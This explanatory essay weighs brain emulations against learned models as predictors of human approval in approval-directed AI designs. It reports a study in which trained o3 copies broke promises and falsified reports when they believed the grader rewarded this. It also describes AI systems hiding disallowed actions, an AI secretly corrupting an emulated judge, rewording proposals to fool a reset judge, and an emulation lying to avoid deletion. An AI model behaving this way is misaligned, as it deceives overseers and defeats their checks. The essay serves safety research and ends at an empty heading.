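# Predicting human approval with brain emulations instead of learned models

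## What an approval predictor is and why trusting it is a problem

An approval predictor is a system that estimates how a particular person would rate a proposed action after thinking it over. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) depend on one. In these proposals, a machine takes whichever action the person would approve of most, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody can rate everything a fast machine might do, so the machine needs to predict the ratings. The usual way to do this is to train a neural network on examples of the person's judgements. Another way, so far only proposed, is to scan the person's brain, build a working copy of it in a computer, and ask the copy to rate the action.

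### The approval-directed rule

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website for essays on mathematics and AI). The essay has two characters, a human called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Hugh is the overseer, the person whose approval counts. For every action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols:

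$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

Here A is the set of available actions, R(a) is the rating between 0 and 1 that the overseer would give action a after long consideration, and the expectation averages over the machine's uncertainty about that rating. The approval predictor provides this expectation.

For example, a household assistant program might get a message from a plumber who can come only on Thursday at nine, when the program's overseer has a dentist's appointment. The program estimates a 70% chance that the appointment is a routine check-up and a 30% chance that it is treatment for a bad tooth.

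| Action | Rating if routine (70%) | Rating if urgent (30%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the plumber and move the dentist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Turn the plumber down | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Ask the overseer first | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the program is unsure, it asks instead of guessing, without anyone having written a rule telling it to defer. It does this because it predicts that the overseer would give a low rating to a guess with bad consequences.

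How the overseer uses the rating scale also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh could either reserve high ratings for actions that were sensible given what Arthur knew, or make the ratings reflect the stakes. For example, Hugh could give 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.995 for needless caution. Staying put would then have an expected rating of about 0.995, compared with 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur would stay.

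Most of the scheme's appeal comes from the rating being hypothetical. Hugh can oversee many machines at once while doing something else. The predicted rating can be the one he would give after several hours of thought, or with assistants and powerful computers that he could never spare for a real decision. He can also judge very small steps. For example, he might rate a chess program's choice of which lines of play to explore, rather than its move, so that the whole system plays far better than he does. Any single decision, though, is limited by the weaker of the two parties, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh.

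### Why everything rests on the predictor

Suppose the predictor in the dentist example wrongly assigns a probability of 1 to the appointment being routine. Moving it now then has an expected rating of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for asking first, so the program moves it. Nothing else in the rule catches the mistake, because the overseer's real opinion enters only through the prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the program acts on an opinion the overseer doesn't hold.

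Christiano thinks many errors of this sort would be mild. If an apathetic overseer rated actions carelessly, the machine would act carelessly, and someone would soon notice. He expects the same would sometimes be true when the machine wrongly predicts what a good overseer would approve. He also advises that, when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes insist on being consulted even if the machine can already predict the answer correctly, so that it also asks when its prediction is confident but wrong.

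These habits help, but they work best on frequent errors. Suppose the overseer personally reviews one decision in a hundred, chosen at random, before it takes effect. If the predictor is often wrong, the overseer will find out within days. But if it is wrong only about one rare kind of action, the first such action has a 99% chance of escaping review, and if that action wipes an archive or empties an account, correcting the rating the next morning does little good. The problem is worse when the predictor oversees other machines, because it then replaces a human check. The trust problem is therefore that people need grounds for relying on the predictor beforehand, and good test results are weak grounds when the tests differ from the cases that matter.

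### Three ways a learned predictor can fail

A learned predictor is trained on examples of human judgement or behaviour. In the version Christiano describes, the overseer can rate an action at any time, and the machine updates its model of approval to fit. He thought this was promising, but added that he "wouldn't want to use it in a high-stakes situation".

One danger is that the predictor generalises wrongly to new cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples from elsewhere in machine learning. A game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A system for spotting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. Both looked correct on data like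 their training data. An approval predictor could fail in the same way. If an overseer has approved nearly every cheap purchase and refused nearly every expensive one, a predictor that learned to approve whatever is cheap would fit the record about as well as one that learned to approve whatever is sensible, but it would wrongly predict approval for cheap counterfeit medicine.

People disagree about how bad such errors would be. In a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed or manipulated, and that a roughly right predictor would therefore keep asking its user what to do and improve from there. By Christiano's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected that a predictor might conclude that humans approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the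 quantity slightly wrong, and endorse something irreversible because it scores highest. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, and that the open question is how hard it is for a machine to notice that. Ryan Carey, commenting on the essay, argued that the problem is the search for a maximum. A predictor can be accurate about the things people ordinarily do and still fail here, because the rule picks the top-rated action, and one gross overestimate among ten thousand candidates is enough to put the wrong action at the top. Christiano's reply makes a crude misreading of human wishes seem less likely, but it is less reassuring about an isolated error far from anything in the training examples.

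A learned predictor may also do its own planning. It might need only pattern recognition to predict what someone will say after a minute's thought, but to predict what they would conclude after two weeks of work on a hard problem, it has to work out much of the problem itself, which includes choosing which lines of thought to follow. Training can produce this skill without anyone knowing how the predictor works inside. If the predictor is good at planning but only fair at working out the person's goal, it will sometimes return a competent plan for the wrong goal. Worse, its planning could serve a goal of its own, and its answers would then be accurate only as long as accuracy served that goal. Christiano compares agents selected for winning approval in tests to humans, whom evolution selected for reproducing but who do not reliably try to reproduce.

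His proposed remedy is to apply the rule inside the machine too, so that it performs each step of a calculation because the overseer would approve of that step. He wrote that the most important question for further work was probably whether anyone can build a capable system like that without goal-directed parts developing in it. He at first doubted that training that treats the system as a black box could produce approval-directed agents. He later decided it probably could, but still wanted to understand exactly what the obstacle was.

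Finally, the predictor may predict the recorded rating rather than the overseer's real judgement. It is trained on numbers that people typed in. These usually reflect what the person thinks, but may not if the person was tired or misled by a description. A predictor that fits the record perfectly will also predict these mistaken ratings, and will give a high rating to an action whose description would fool the overseer. More training on the same kind of record does not help, because the predictions already match the recorded ratings, which are the only available measure of error.

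### A test of what a trained model is tracking

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for a failure closely related to this last one in a real training run. They studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at several points during reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They worried that the model might come to do what it believes the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the model would act the same way in either case.

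To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents that presented certain claims as fact. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model may disbelieve a statement in its instructions, or respond to it as a test. They gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everybody likes it, and could then change its behaviour to please the user. With the preferences opposed, any difference between the copies shows which party the model follows.

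Each copy then received a coding job and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though the job couldn't be done without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that early in the training run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24% of the time. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports.

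These findings carry over to approval predictors only in part. The o3 versions in the experiment had no safety training, and on some ordinary coding tests the trend was weak or mixed. The models were also performing tasks, not predicting anyone's approval. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the main cause, so a predictor trained only to match past ratings might be less prone to the problem. Still, the late model's honesty in the 9% condition would have passed most inspections, even though it depended on a belief about scoring that inspectors could not have inferred from its behaviour. Anyone who trains an approval predictor against a score and then tests it with similar scores faces the same uncertainty about why it did well.

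### Emulating a brain, and how that differs from imitating a person

The alternative predictor is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes it as one-to-one modelling of the function of the entire brain. A video script, *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, compares it to programs that make an ordinary computer behave exactly like a handheld games console, so that the computer can run the console's games.

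Making a brain emulation would take four steps, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place. With present methods, this happens after death. They then scan the brain, which destroys the tissue. The established technique is to cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each with an electron microscope. A newer technique swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, are visible under a light microscope.

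The third step turns the scan into a model. Software follows each neuron from image to image and assembles a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. The map does not show how the neurons behave, so modellers give each neuron a set of equations. These equations need values such as how fast a neuron recovers after firing and how strong a given synapse is (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). Modellers set the values from recordings of living brains where recordings exist, and otherwise infer them from structure. In the last step, a computer runs the model by repeatedly calculating each neuron's activity from the signals reaching it, while other software feeds in sights and sounds and converts the output into speech or movement. Nobody has done this for a human being, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) says only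 that it might happen in our lifetime.

Training a network to imitate someone is different from emulating their brain, even if the two gave the same answers for a while. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by whatever means, from an emulation, which matches them by carrying out the same internal processes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary is their example of a simulation. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different internal processes could have produced the same text. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

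Approval ratings record much less about a person's thinking than a diary does. A learned predictor has to infer the person's judgement from those ratings, whereas an emulation starts from the brain processes that produce the judgement. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, separate from whether a model counts as an emulation, and a model can have the right kind of internal processes and still get them badly wrong.

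An emulated judge is a brain emulation used as an approval predictor, which receives descriptions of actions and returns ratings. One view is that people could have better grounds for trusting an emulated judge than for trusting a learned predictor, because the emulation would reach its verdicts for the same reasons as the person it copies, and people have long experience of deciding whom to trust. Another view is that the trust problem remains, because the copy may be inaccurate and would lead a strange life. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, takes the second view and doubts that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such circumstances.

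## The case that a copied brain can be trusted where a trained model cannot

### A goal defined through one brain

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity*, published in April 2012, proposed a way to give a machine a goal without writing down what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for the general approach, in which designers specify a procedure that would arrive at values instead of listing them. In the simple version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the utility U(w) of a possible world w is how good a person would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. That version doesn't specify the process, which Christiano tried to define mathematically.

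His definition has two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain, chosen by searching for a model that explains scans of that brain. T is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. The modelled person works with T for as long as they like, then outputs a number. The machine's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The person might, for example, use T to work out what the machine has been doing and output a high number only if it has behaved well. Christiano's *formalizing value extrapolation*, a short summary for an online forum, describes the idea as giving an emulated human powerful resources and adopting whatever values they settle on. He expected the person to begin by building a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues.

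Nobody could carry out this calculation, but the machine only has to reason about how it would come out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to state and hopeless to compute exactly, though it is clearly more than a million. Christiano hoped that a machine could similarly be sure that the person would object to torture without knowing anything else about their final views.

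A commenter on the summary doubted this, and imagined a definition containing only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a short fingerprint from which nobody can in practice recover the original file. The definition would be just as precise, but the machine could not work out from it that the person opposes torture. Christiano replied that the machine could use the understanding that humans already have of each other, or simply ask. The machine would then again be predicting what a person would say, and its prediction might be wrong. Running an emulation would avoid that prediction, since the rating would come from the copied person.

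Christiano claimed that his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that his proposal hides ethical decisions among technical ones. Somebody has to decide whose brain to model, at what point in that person's life, in what surroundings and for how long. Somebody would have to make the same decisions for an emulated judge.

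### Emulations as a known quantity

Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, considered emulations that people might actually build. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what human minds can.) Salamon argued that designing a machine with acceptable values requires great precision, because the range of possible values is vast and most of the ways a powerful machine could rearrange the world would kill us. She considered an emulation a "relatively known quantity" because it has the values of the person it copies. Its operators can also test it, restart it from the beginning and retest it.

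Salamon was mainly interested in gaining time. If one project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, its emulated researchers would have four thousand years to design safety measures. She did not regard emulation as a stable state, since emulated researchers could build AGI sooner than human ones. She was also unsure whether anyone could make emulation come first, because the advances in hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience that it needs also speed up brain-like AI.

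In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that testing a copy might be more informative than testing a person, because every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. Testers can put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, watch the software while it runs, and apply what they learn to untested copies. An employer can't do this with a job applicant, who remembers the interview and has changed a little by the first day of work. To stop later experience from changing the copies' values, Shulman suggested deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one, if the copies consented.

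He was writing about economic and political competition between groups of copies. He warned that whoever controlled a reliably loyal copy could staff an entire army and police force with duplicates of it, and so enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. An emulated judge would need the same sort of reliability for a narrower job.

### The copying argument

These ideas combine into an argument for using a brain emulation as an approval predictor:

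1. The right answer to an approval question is the rating the overseer would give after considering the action.
2. Processes in the overseer's brain produce that rating.
3. A model that reproduces those processes closely enough will rate actions as the overseer would, including actions unlike any in the tests.
4. Engineers can check how closely it reproduces them by comparing its parts and their activity with real brain tissue, as well as by comparing its ratings with the overseer's.
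5. People can therefore have good grounds for relying on the model in new cases before those cases arise, which test results alone cannot give them for a learned predictor.

The most important claim is the one about untested actions. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* defends it by pointing out that people use the same brain for new tasks as for old ones. An overseer would reject counterfeit medicine after thinking about what it might do to someone, and so would an accurate copy of the overseer's brain, whereas a predictor that has learned to approve whatever is cheap would accept it.

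The researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, gave a more technical reason in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion of his plan to scan and run human brains. Another participant asked whether a large neural network could learn to predict brain activity the way language models predict words. Dalrymple thought this would be slightly better than predicting words, because brain activity gives more information about what produces behaviour, but that the network could still go badly wrong in situations unlike its training data. He saw a real difference only if researchers could measure the physical structure that produces all the activity. They could then deduce what the brain would do instead of extrapolating from what it had done, and the biases of any learning algorithm used along the way would "end up having no impact".

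Suppose someone trains a network to imitate a pocket calculator, using a million sums whose answers are all below ten thousand. Many rules fit those sums perfectly but give different results when an answer is too long for the display. Which one the network learns depends on how it was built and trained, and no one can tell from the sums whether it is the calculator's rule. Someone with the calculator's full circuit diagram could work out what the calculator does when an answer is too long.

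The analogy depends on how good the brain's "circuit diagram" is. Dalrymple's plan included a machine-learning team to learn how scanned structure translates into equations for neural activity. The team's methods would also have biases, but these would matter only where measurements were missing and training filled the gap, not where the measurements left only one possible answer.

Anders Sandberg, another participant in the discussion, added that an emulation's failures should be easier to recognise, because people know roughly how human minds work and many of the signs that something is seriously wrong with one. When an emulation fails, he expects the failure to be "human, all too human". A tired, resentful or self-deceiving emulation would be a problem, but managers and courts have long dealt with such people, whereas they have no comparable experience with a network that has learned to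 approve anything with a low price.

Sandberg thought the argument depended on whether emulations would be human-like or merely "humanish", meaning similar in behaviour but different in how they work. He gave two reasons to expect them to be human-like. An emulation has to follow the structure of a real brain, and experimenters could check whether it responds for the same reasons as the biological system. For example, if a judge rejects a plan because it remembers a similar plan going wrong, suppressing activity in the circuits that hold the memory should change the rating. Sandberg also suggested, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the simplest way to fake a great many features of something is to be that thing. This argument is stronger for a model built from brain structure than for one trained on ratings, because a short list of ratings has few features to fake.

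### Why training might produce an alien actress

A possible shortcut is to ask an existing language model to play the overseer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that such a model has learned to continue text by every sort of person in its training data. Its makers can't anticipate every context, so they can't guarantee which sort of person it will imitate in a new one. Further training on one person's words and choices would narrow the range, but another problem, with prediction itself, would remain.

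Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of someone making up nonsense words and ending with "mongo". Saying the word takes almost no effort, but a mind that heard the earlier words and gave "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next would need a very detailed understanding of the speaker. Similarly, an actress who knows you well enough to foresee your errors can play you by making them, without necessarily being as error-prone as you. Yudkowsky concludes that learning to predict people is harder than being a person, and that a network trained to do it would probably not think as people do.

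*Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls this the alien actress argument and explains it in terms of the amount of computation required. One run of a program that simulates a person perfectly produces one thing the person might do. But training usually scores a model on the probability it assigned to what the person actually did. To estimate that probability, the program has to run many times and count how often the simulated person does the same thing.

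The computation needed grows quickly when the prediction depends on earlier behaviour. Suppose a person has made ten choices, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, and we want to predict the eleventh. The predictor has a record of the choices but not of the mood and thoughts behind them. One simple method is to run the simulation many times from the start, keep the runs that match all ten choices, and see what happens next. Only about one run in 1,024 would match, so collecting 100 matching runs would take about 102,400 attempts. Training therefore favours a system that can work out the probabilities with less computation, by reasoning about the person from outside. Such a system could be more capable than the person and quite unlike them.

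This doesn't show that the system would be hostile, and the post leaves open whether it would have long-term aims of its own. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that a difficult training task does not determine how the trained network works inside. The argument is also weaker for approval ratings than for free text. If a rating scale has ten possible answers, a few hundred runs would be enough to estimate their probabilities well. The argument becomes stronger again when the rating comes after long thought, because much of what determines the answer is then hidden from the predictor.

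As a remedy, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests giving the model recordings of the person's brain activity during training. If the model's information completely determined the person's next action, one run of a simulation would give both the action and its probability, so an actress would have no advantage. The recordings would gradually become more out of date, so that the model would have to work out the next action instead of reading off a decision already made. The post also advises training from scratch, because a large existing model might already be more capable than the person.

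An emulation built from a complete scan avoids the difficulty in another way. Engineers build it to reproduce the brain's parts and don't adjust it to score well at prediction, so there is no pressure for it to become a different mind that imitates the person. However, it produces only one rating at a time, so its operators have to run it repeatedly to learn how its ratings vary.

### Whether a copy would side with its original

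An accurate copy of a person could still act against that person, just as people with similar characters sometimes cheat each other. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* distinguishes two claims. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If such an emulation became very powerful, it would protect the original, including from its own successors. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that the two can agree almost perfectly, even to the point where the emulation pursues what the original wanted before the scan and gives its own welfare no special weight.

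The post's author is confident of the weak claim, as long as nobody does something like running the emulation 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it goes insane. The author thinks the strong claim is roughly true of some people but not others, and grants that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. The author also suspects that close agreement would usually break down over a long time unless the emulation kept studying its original. Much of the evidence is introspective. The author expects to feel sentimental about the original after being copied, and already avoids squashing bugs as half-serious practice for not turning on weaker versions.

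If the weak claim is true, an emulated judge offers some protection against catastrophe, because a judge that cares a little about the overseer should give a terrible rating to an action that would kill them. It could still favour itself in smaller matters. If a machine asked whether to spend the overseer's savings on a house or on computers that would let the emulation run for longer, such a judge might recommend the computers. If the strong claim held for this overseer, and the operators treated the emulation well, the emulation would give the same answer as the overseer, even though it could gain from giving a different one.

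A copy that cares about the overseer could also still predict their approval inaccurately. If the overseer wanted to take up climbing, a devoted copy might give a low rating to buying the equipment because it wants the overseer to stay alive, even though the overseer would approve of it. An emulated judge needs to report what the overseer would approve of, and neither claim guarantees that it will.

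### How operators would put a question to the judge

The procedure follows from Shulman's scheme of saved states and short-lived copies. Suppose the household program has to check whether to move a dental appointment to make room for the plumber's visit.

1. The operators load the saved state, a stored version of the emulation at a moment when it was rested, alert and familiar with its task.
2. They present the action, along with whatever the household program knows about the appointment, the plumber and the other options.
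3. They let the emulation think for several hours of subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it. At a thousand times human speed, four subjective hours take 14.4 seconds.
4. They record its rating, from 0 to 1.
5. They reset the emulation, returning it to its saved state, so that it remembers nothing of the session.
6. They repeat the process until they have enough ratings to average.

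Resetting the emulation keeps the judge as fresh for the thousandth question as for the first, so it can't grow tired and careless, and nobody can wear it down by asking repeatedly. If a question needs background knowledge, Shulman's method is to let the emulation learn the material once, save it again, and start later sessions from that copy.

The drawback is that every session ends with the deletion of that copy. A judge that regarded this as death might try to bargain, or give false ratings to avoid it. Shulman thought some people would accept deletion, either because they would regard the survival of a nearly identical copy as their own or because they valued the work enough. He cited a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly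 fewer that the person dies.

Repeating a question helps only if the answer can vary. A program that starts from the same state, receives the same input and contains no randomness will give the same rating every time. But real neurons are noisy, and an emulation would probably use random numbers to simulate that noise. A small difference early in a session could lead the judge to remember a different past experience and reach a different verdict. Averaging the ratings from many sessions then estimates the expected rating that the approval-directed rule uses.

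Suppose that ratings of the same action have a standard deviation σ of 0.2 between sessions, and that the operators run each of two actions n times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is the typical size of its random error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the true average ratings differ by δ, and the operators want that difference to equal two standard errors, they need

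$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a difference of 0.05, this gives 8 × 0.04 / 0.0025 = 128 runs of each action. The better action would then have the higher average about 98% of the time. With four subjective hours per run, the cost for other differences would be:

| True difference | Runs of each action | Subjective time for both actions | Clock time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
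| 0.2 | 8 | 64 hours | 4 minutes |
| 0.05 | 128 | 1,024 hours | 1 hour |
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 25,600 hours | 26 hours |

The clock times are for running one emulation at a time. More computers would shorten the total time, because each run starts from the saved state and doesn't depend on the others.

The method suits a short list of serious options better than a search through thousands. Giving each of 10,000 actions 128 runs would take about 5.1 million subjective hours, or 584 years. Choosing the action with the highest average rating would also favour actions that had been lucky in their runs. If all 10,000 were equally good, the winner's average would typically be about 0.07 too high. The operators could correct this error by running the winner again and using only the new ratings.

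More runs can't correct a mistake that every copy shares. If the scan left out something that makes the overseer cautious about medicines, all 128 copies would be too relaxed about them, and the average would look precise while being wrong.

### What the argument needs

The copying argument therefore depends on several conditions:

- The scan and the equations capture everything that matters to the overseer's judgement. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, gives a practical standard for this: using the simulation in place of the original should make almost no difference to the expected value of the result.
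- If the emulation leaves out parts of the brain, or training fills gaps in the scan, those parts make little difference to the ratings.
- People can detect an inaccurate copy before they rely on it, using evidence from inside the emulation as well as its answers.
- The emulation keeps the overseer's values through a session, including long and fast ones, and a reset removes any change before the next.
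- The emulation reports its real judgement even when it dislikes its situation or would gain from a different answer.
- The overseer is someone whose considered approval is a safe guide to action, which some people doubt of any human.

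## The case that the trust problem returns in another form

Even if the scan misses nothing and the emulated judge reasons exactly as the overseer would, sceptics doubt that anyone should rely on it. An exact copy has the overseer's failings, knows only what it reads about an action, and will sometimes approve of things it shouldn't. Sceptics also ask who would build the copy, whether a learned predictor would work as well, and whether anyone could build an emulation in time at an affordable price.

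### A perfect copy of an imperfect person

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether a human emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system. People lie, hold grudges and misjudge things outside their experience, and an exact copy would do the same.

Human failings affect every approval predictor equally. If the overseer would approve of cheating a business rival, a flawless learned predictor would also predict a high rating, and the machine would cheat because of the choice of overseer. The memo's doubt about the strange life of a copy applies specifically to emulation. An emulated judge may know that it is a copy, that strangers control its clock, and that they will delete it in a few hours. Suppose a machine asks whether to refuse the overseer's brother a loan. Only the overseer will have to face the brother at the next family dinner, so the overseer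 and the copy could give different ratings even though the copy is exact.

In his Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano raised a similar worry about long reflection. Thinking for a very long time, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, might change his priorities. He might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation, which would be true of an emulated judge. He proposed using what he would say after only a few hours, which he thought was close enough to real life, especially if he spent those hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

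Operators could imitate normal conditions with a simulation of the overseer's own study, and the overseer could rehearse the work before the scan. But an emulation that knows it is an emulation isn't living under normal conditions, and operators who hide this from it have to keep deceiving an intelligent person with hours to think. Short sessions also lose the judgement that the overseer would reach after weeks of work, which was one of the attractions of predicting approval instead of asking for it.

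### Who describes the action

The approval-directed rule needs R(a), the rating the overseer would give action a after considering it properly. The emulated judge gives R(d), its rating of a description d. An exact copy guarantees only that R(d) is the rating the overseer would have given after reading the same description.

Suppose the household program proposes to cut spending by cancelling a storage subscription that nobody has opened for a year. The judge rates this 0.9, as the overseer would. But the subscription is the only backup of the family's photographs, and nobody opens it because it runs automatically. The description was true but left this out, and a better scan would not have changed the rating.

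A program might leave out the important fact by accident, but some AI systems have hidden things in ways that look deliberate. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies what happens inside models. The incidents the team has had to investigate have included attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

Resetting the emulated judge to its saved state after each session makes it easier to manipulate, because it hears every version of a proposal as if for the first time. A person who heard the same proposal in five different wordings would become suspicious. A program that sees the judge's ratings could keep rewording its proposal until one version passes. To prevent this, operators would have to hide the ratings from the program, limit how often it can resubmit, and show the judge all the earlier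 versions.

The best reply is that the judge doesn't have to rely on a summary. Christiano expected that the overseer might want to understand what the machine is thinking and why, so he suggested giving the overseer enough time and resources to study its thoughts, or letting several instances of the overseer communicate as they follow those thoughts. The overseer could also approve only changes that keep the machine's thinking comprehensible. Emulation is well suited to using several instances. One copy could examine the storage account, another could read the program's logs, and both could leave notes for the copy that gives the rating. This works as long as the records are genuine and the copies can understand them. If the untrusted program also writes the logs, the copies are relying on evidence from the program they are investigating.

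### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Carey objected to learned predictors because a search for the top-rated action will find any isolated overestimate. An exact copy of the overseer's brain removes the predictor's errors but keeps the overseer's own. Christiano distinguishes reported approval from real approval. The overseer might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and a machine that maximises his ratings might find and take that action.

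Suppose one candidate in a million would fool the overseer into giving it the highest rating of all. If the machine considers N candidates drawn at random, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{N}$$

This probability is 0.001% with ten candidates, 1% with ten thousand, 63% with a million, and more than 99.99% with ten million. A capable planner would not draw candidates at random, so it might reach such an action much sooner. Averaging over many sessions doesn't help, just as it doesn't help with a faulty scan.

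Christiano's answer is to apply the approval rule to each step of the machine's reasoning, the same remedy he proposed for planning inside a predictor. The overseer would not approve of looking for plans that he will misunderstand. Christiano writes that actions that win reported but not real approval "don't lead to approval for approved reasons".

No emulation could rate every step of a program that takes millions of steps a second. If a learned predictor rates them instead, the trust problem that the emulation was meant to remove comes back. Christiano accepts that low-level steps will follow simple rules of thumb chosen beforehand, so the emulation could approve the rules once, without time pressure, instead of rating each step. It would then need to foresee how the rules behave together, which is hard for a person and equally hard for an emulation of one.

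A cruder protection is to stop always choosing the highest-rated action. Suppose the judge correctly rates one candidate in ten above 0.8 and mistakenly rates one in a million that high. A machine that picks at random from the candidates rated above 0.8 will choose a wrongly rated one about once in 100,000 decisions. It will also often pass over the best action, and this estimate holds only if whatever proposes the candidates isn't itself searching for the judge's mistakes.

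### Trusting whoever builds the copy

People could not assemble a human brain emulation by hand. In one sample of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate. AI would have to do most of this work, and possibly much of the science too.

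Yudkowsky imagines someone telling a powerful AI to "upload this human and run them as a simulation". The AI obeys, but a tiny systematic error in how it models serotonin, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, turns the simulated person into a psychopath. That error would be unintentional, but an AI with aims of its own might deliberately build an emulation that judged soundly on every subject except proposals that increased the AI's power. It could spread the alteration over so many synapses that no single change stood out from the brain's ordinary noise.

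This seems to defeat the purpose, since anyone who can trust an AI to build the judge could apparently trust it to do the judging. But building a brain model is a single task with intermediate products that people can compare with real tissue, whereas rating new actions never ends and has no known correct answers to check against. Yudkowsky would prefer to check the AI's methods on neurons, synapses and pieces of tissue no larger than two interacting cortical columns, which are small vertical units of the brain's outer layer. If the pieces behaved correctly, the whole should too. Part of his reason is ethical, since checking with whole simulated brains could mean creating millions of people and killing them ten seconds later.

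Checking a sample catches widespread faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose reviewers retrace 10,000 randomly chosen neurons, which would take about 35,000 hours. If the AI had miswired one neuron in a thousand, the reviewers would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing the fault. If it had miswired one in a million, they would miss the fault 99% of the time, although 86,000 neurons would be wrong. Whether that many could corrupt a person's judgement would depend on which ones they were.

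Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, proposed a contest between two equally capable AIs. The first builds the model and has to make its responses hard to distinguish from the real brain's, while the second tries to tell them apart. He thought a powerful system would probably find an important difference easily, and guessed that Yudkowsky would call this "way too hard to count on". The operators would also need to know that the second AI wasn't helping the first.

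A slower route is to use narrower tools. Schons describes PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked tracings. It rejects implausible joins between fragments and reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. The program makes mistakes, but it only scores joins between bits of neuron, so nobody needs to worry that it is trying to influence the judge. Even an eightyfold reduction would leave almost four billion hours of checking for a human brain, so this route needs much better tools and probably decades to develop them.

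### Whether a learned predictor would do as well

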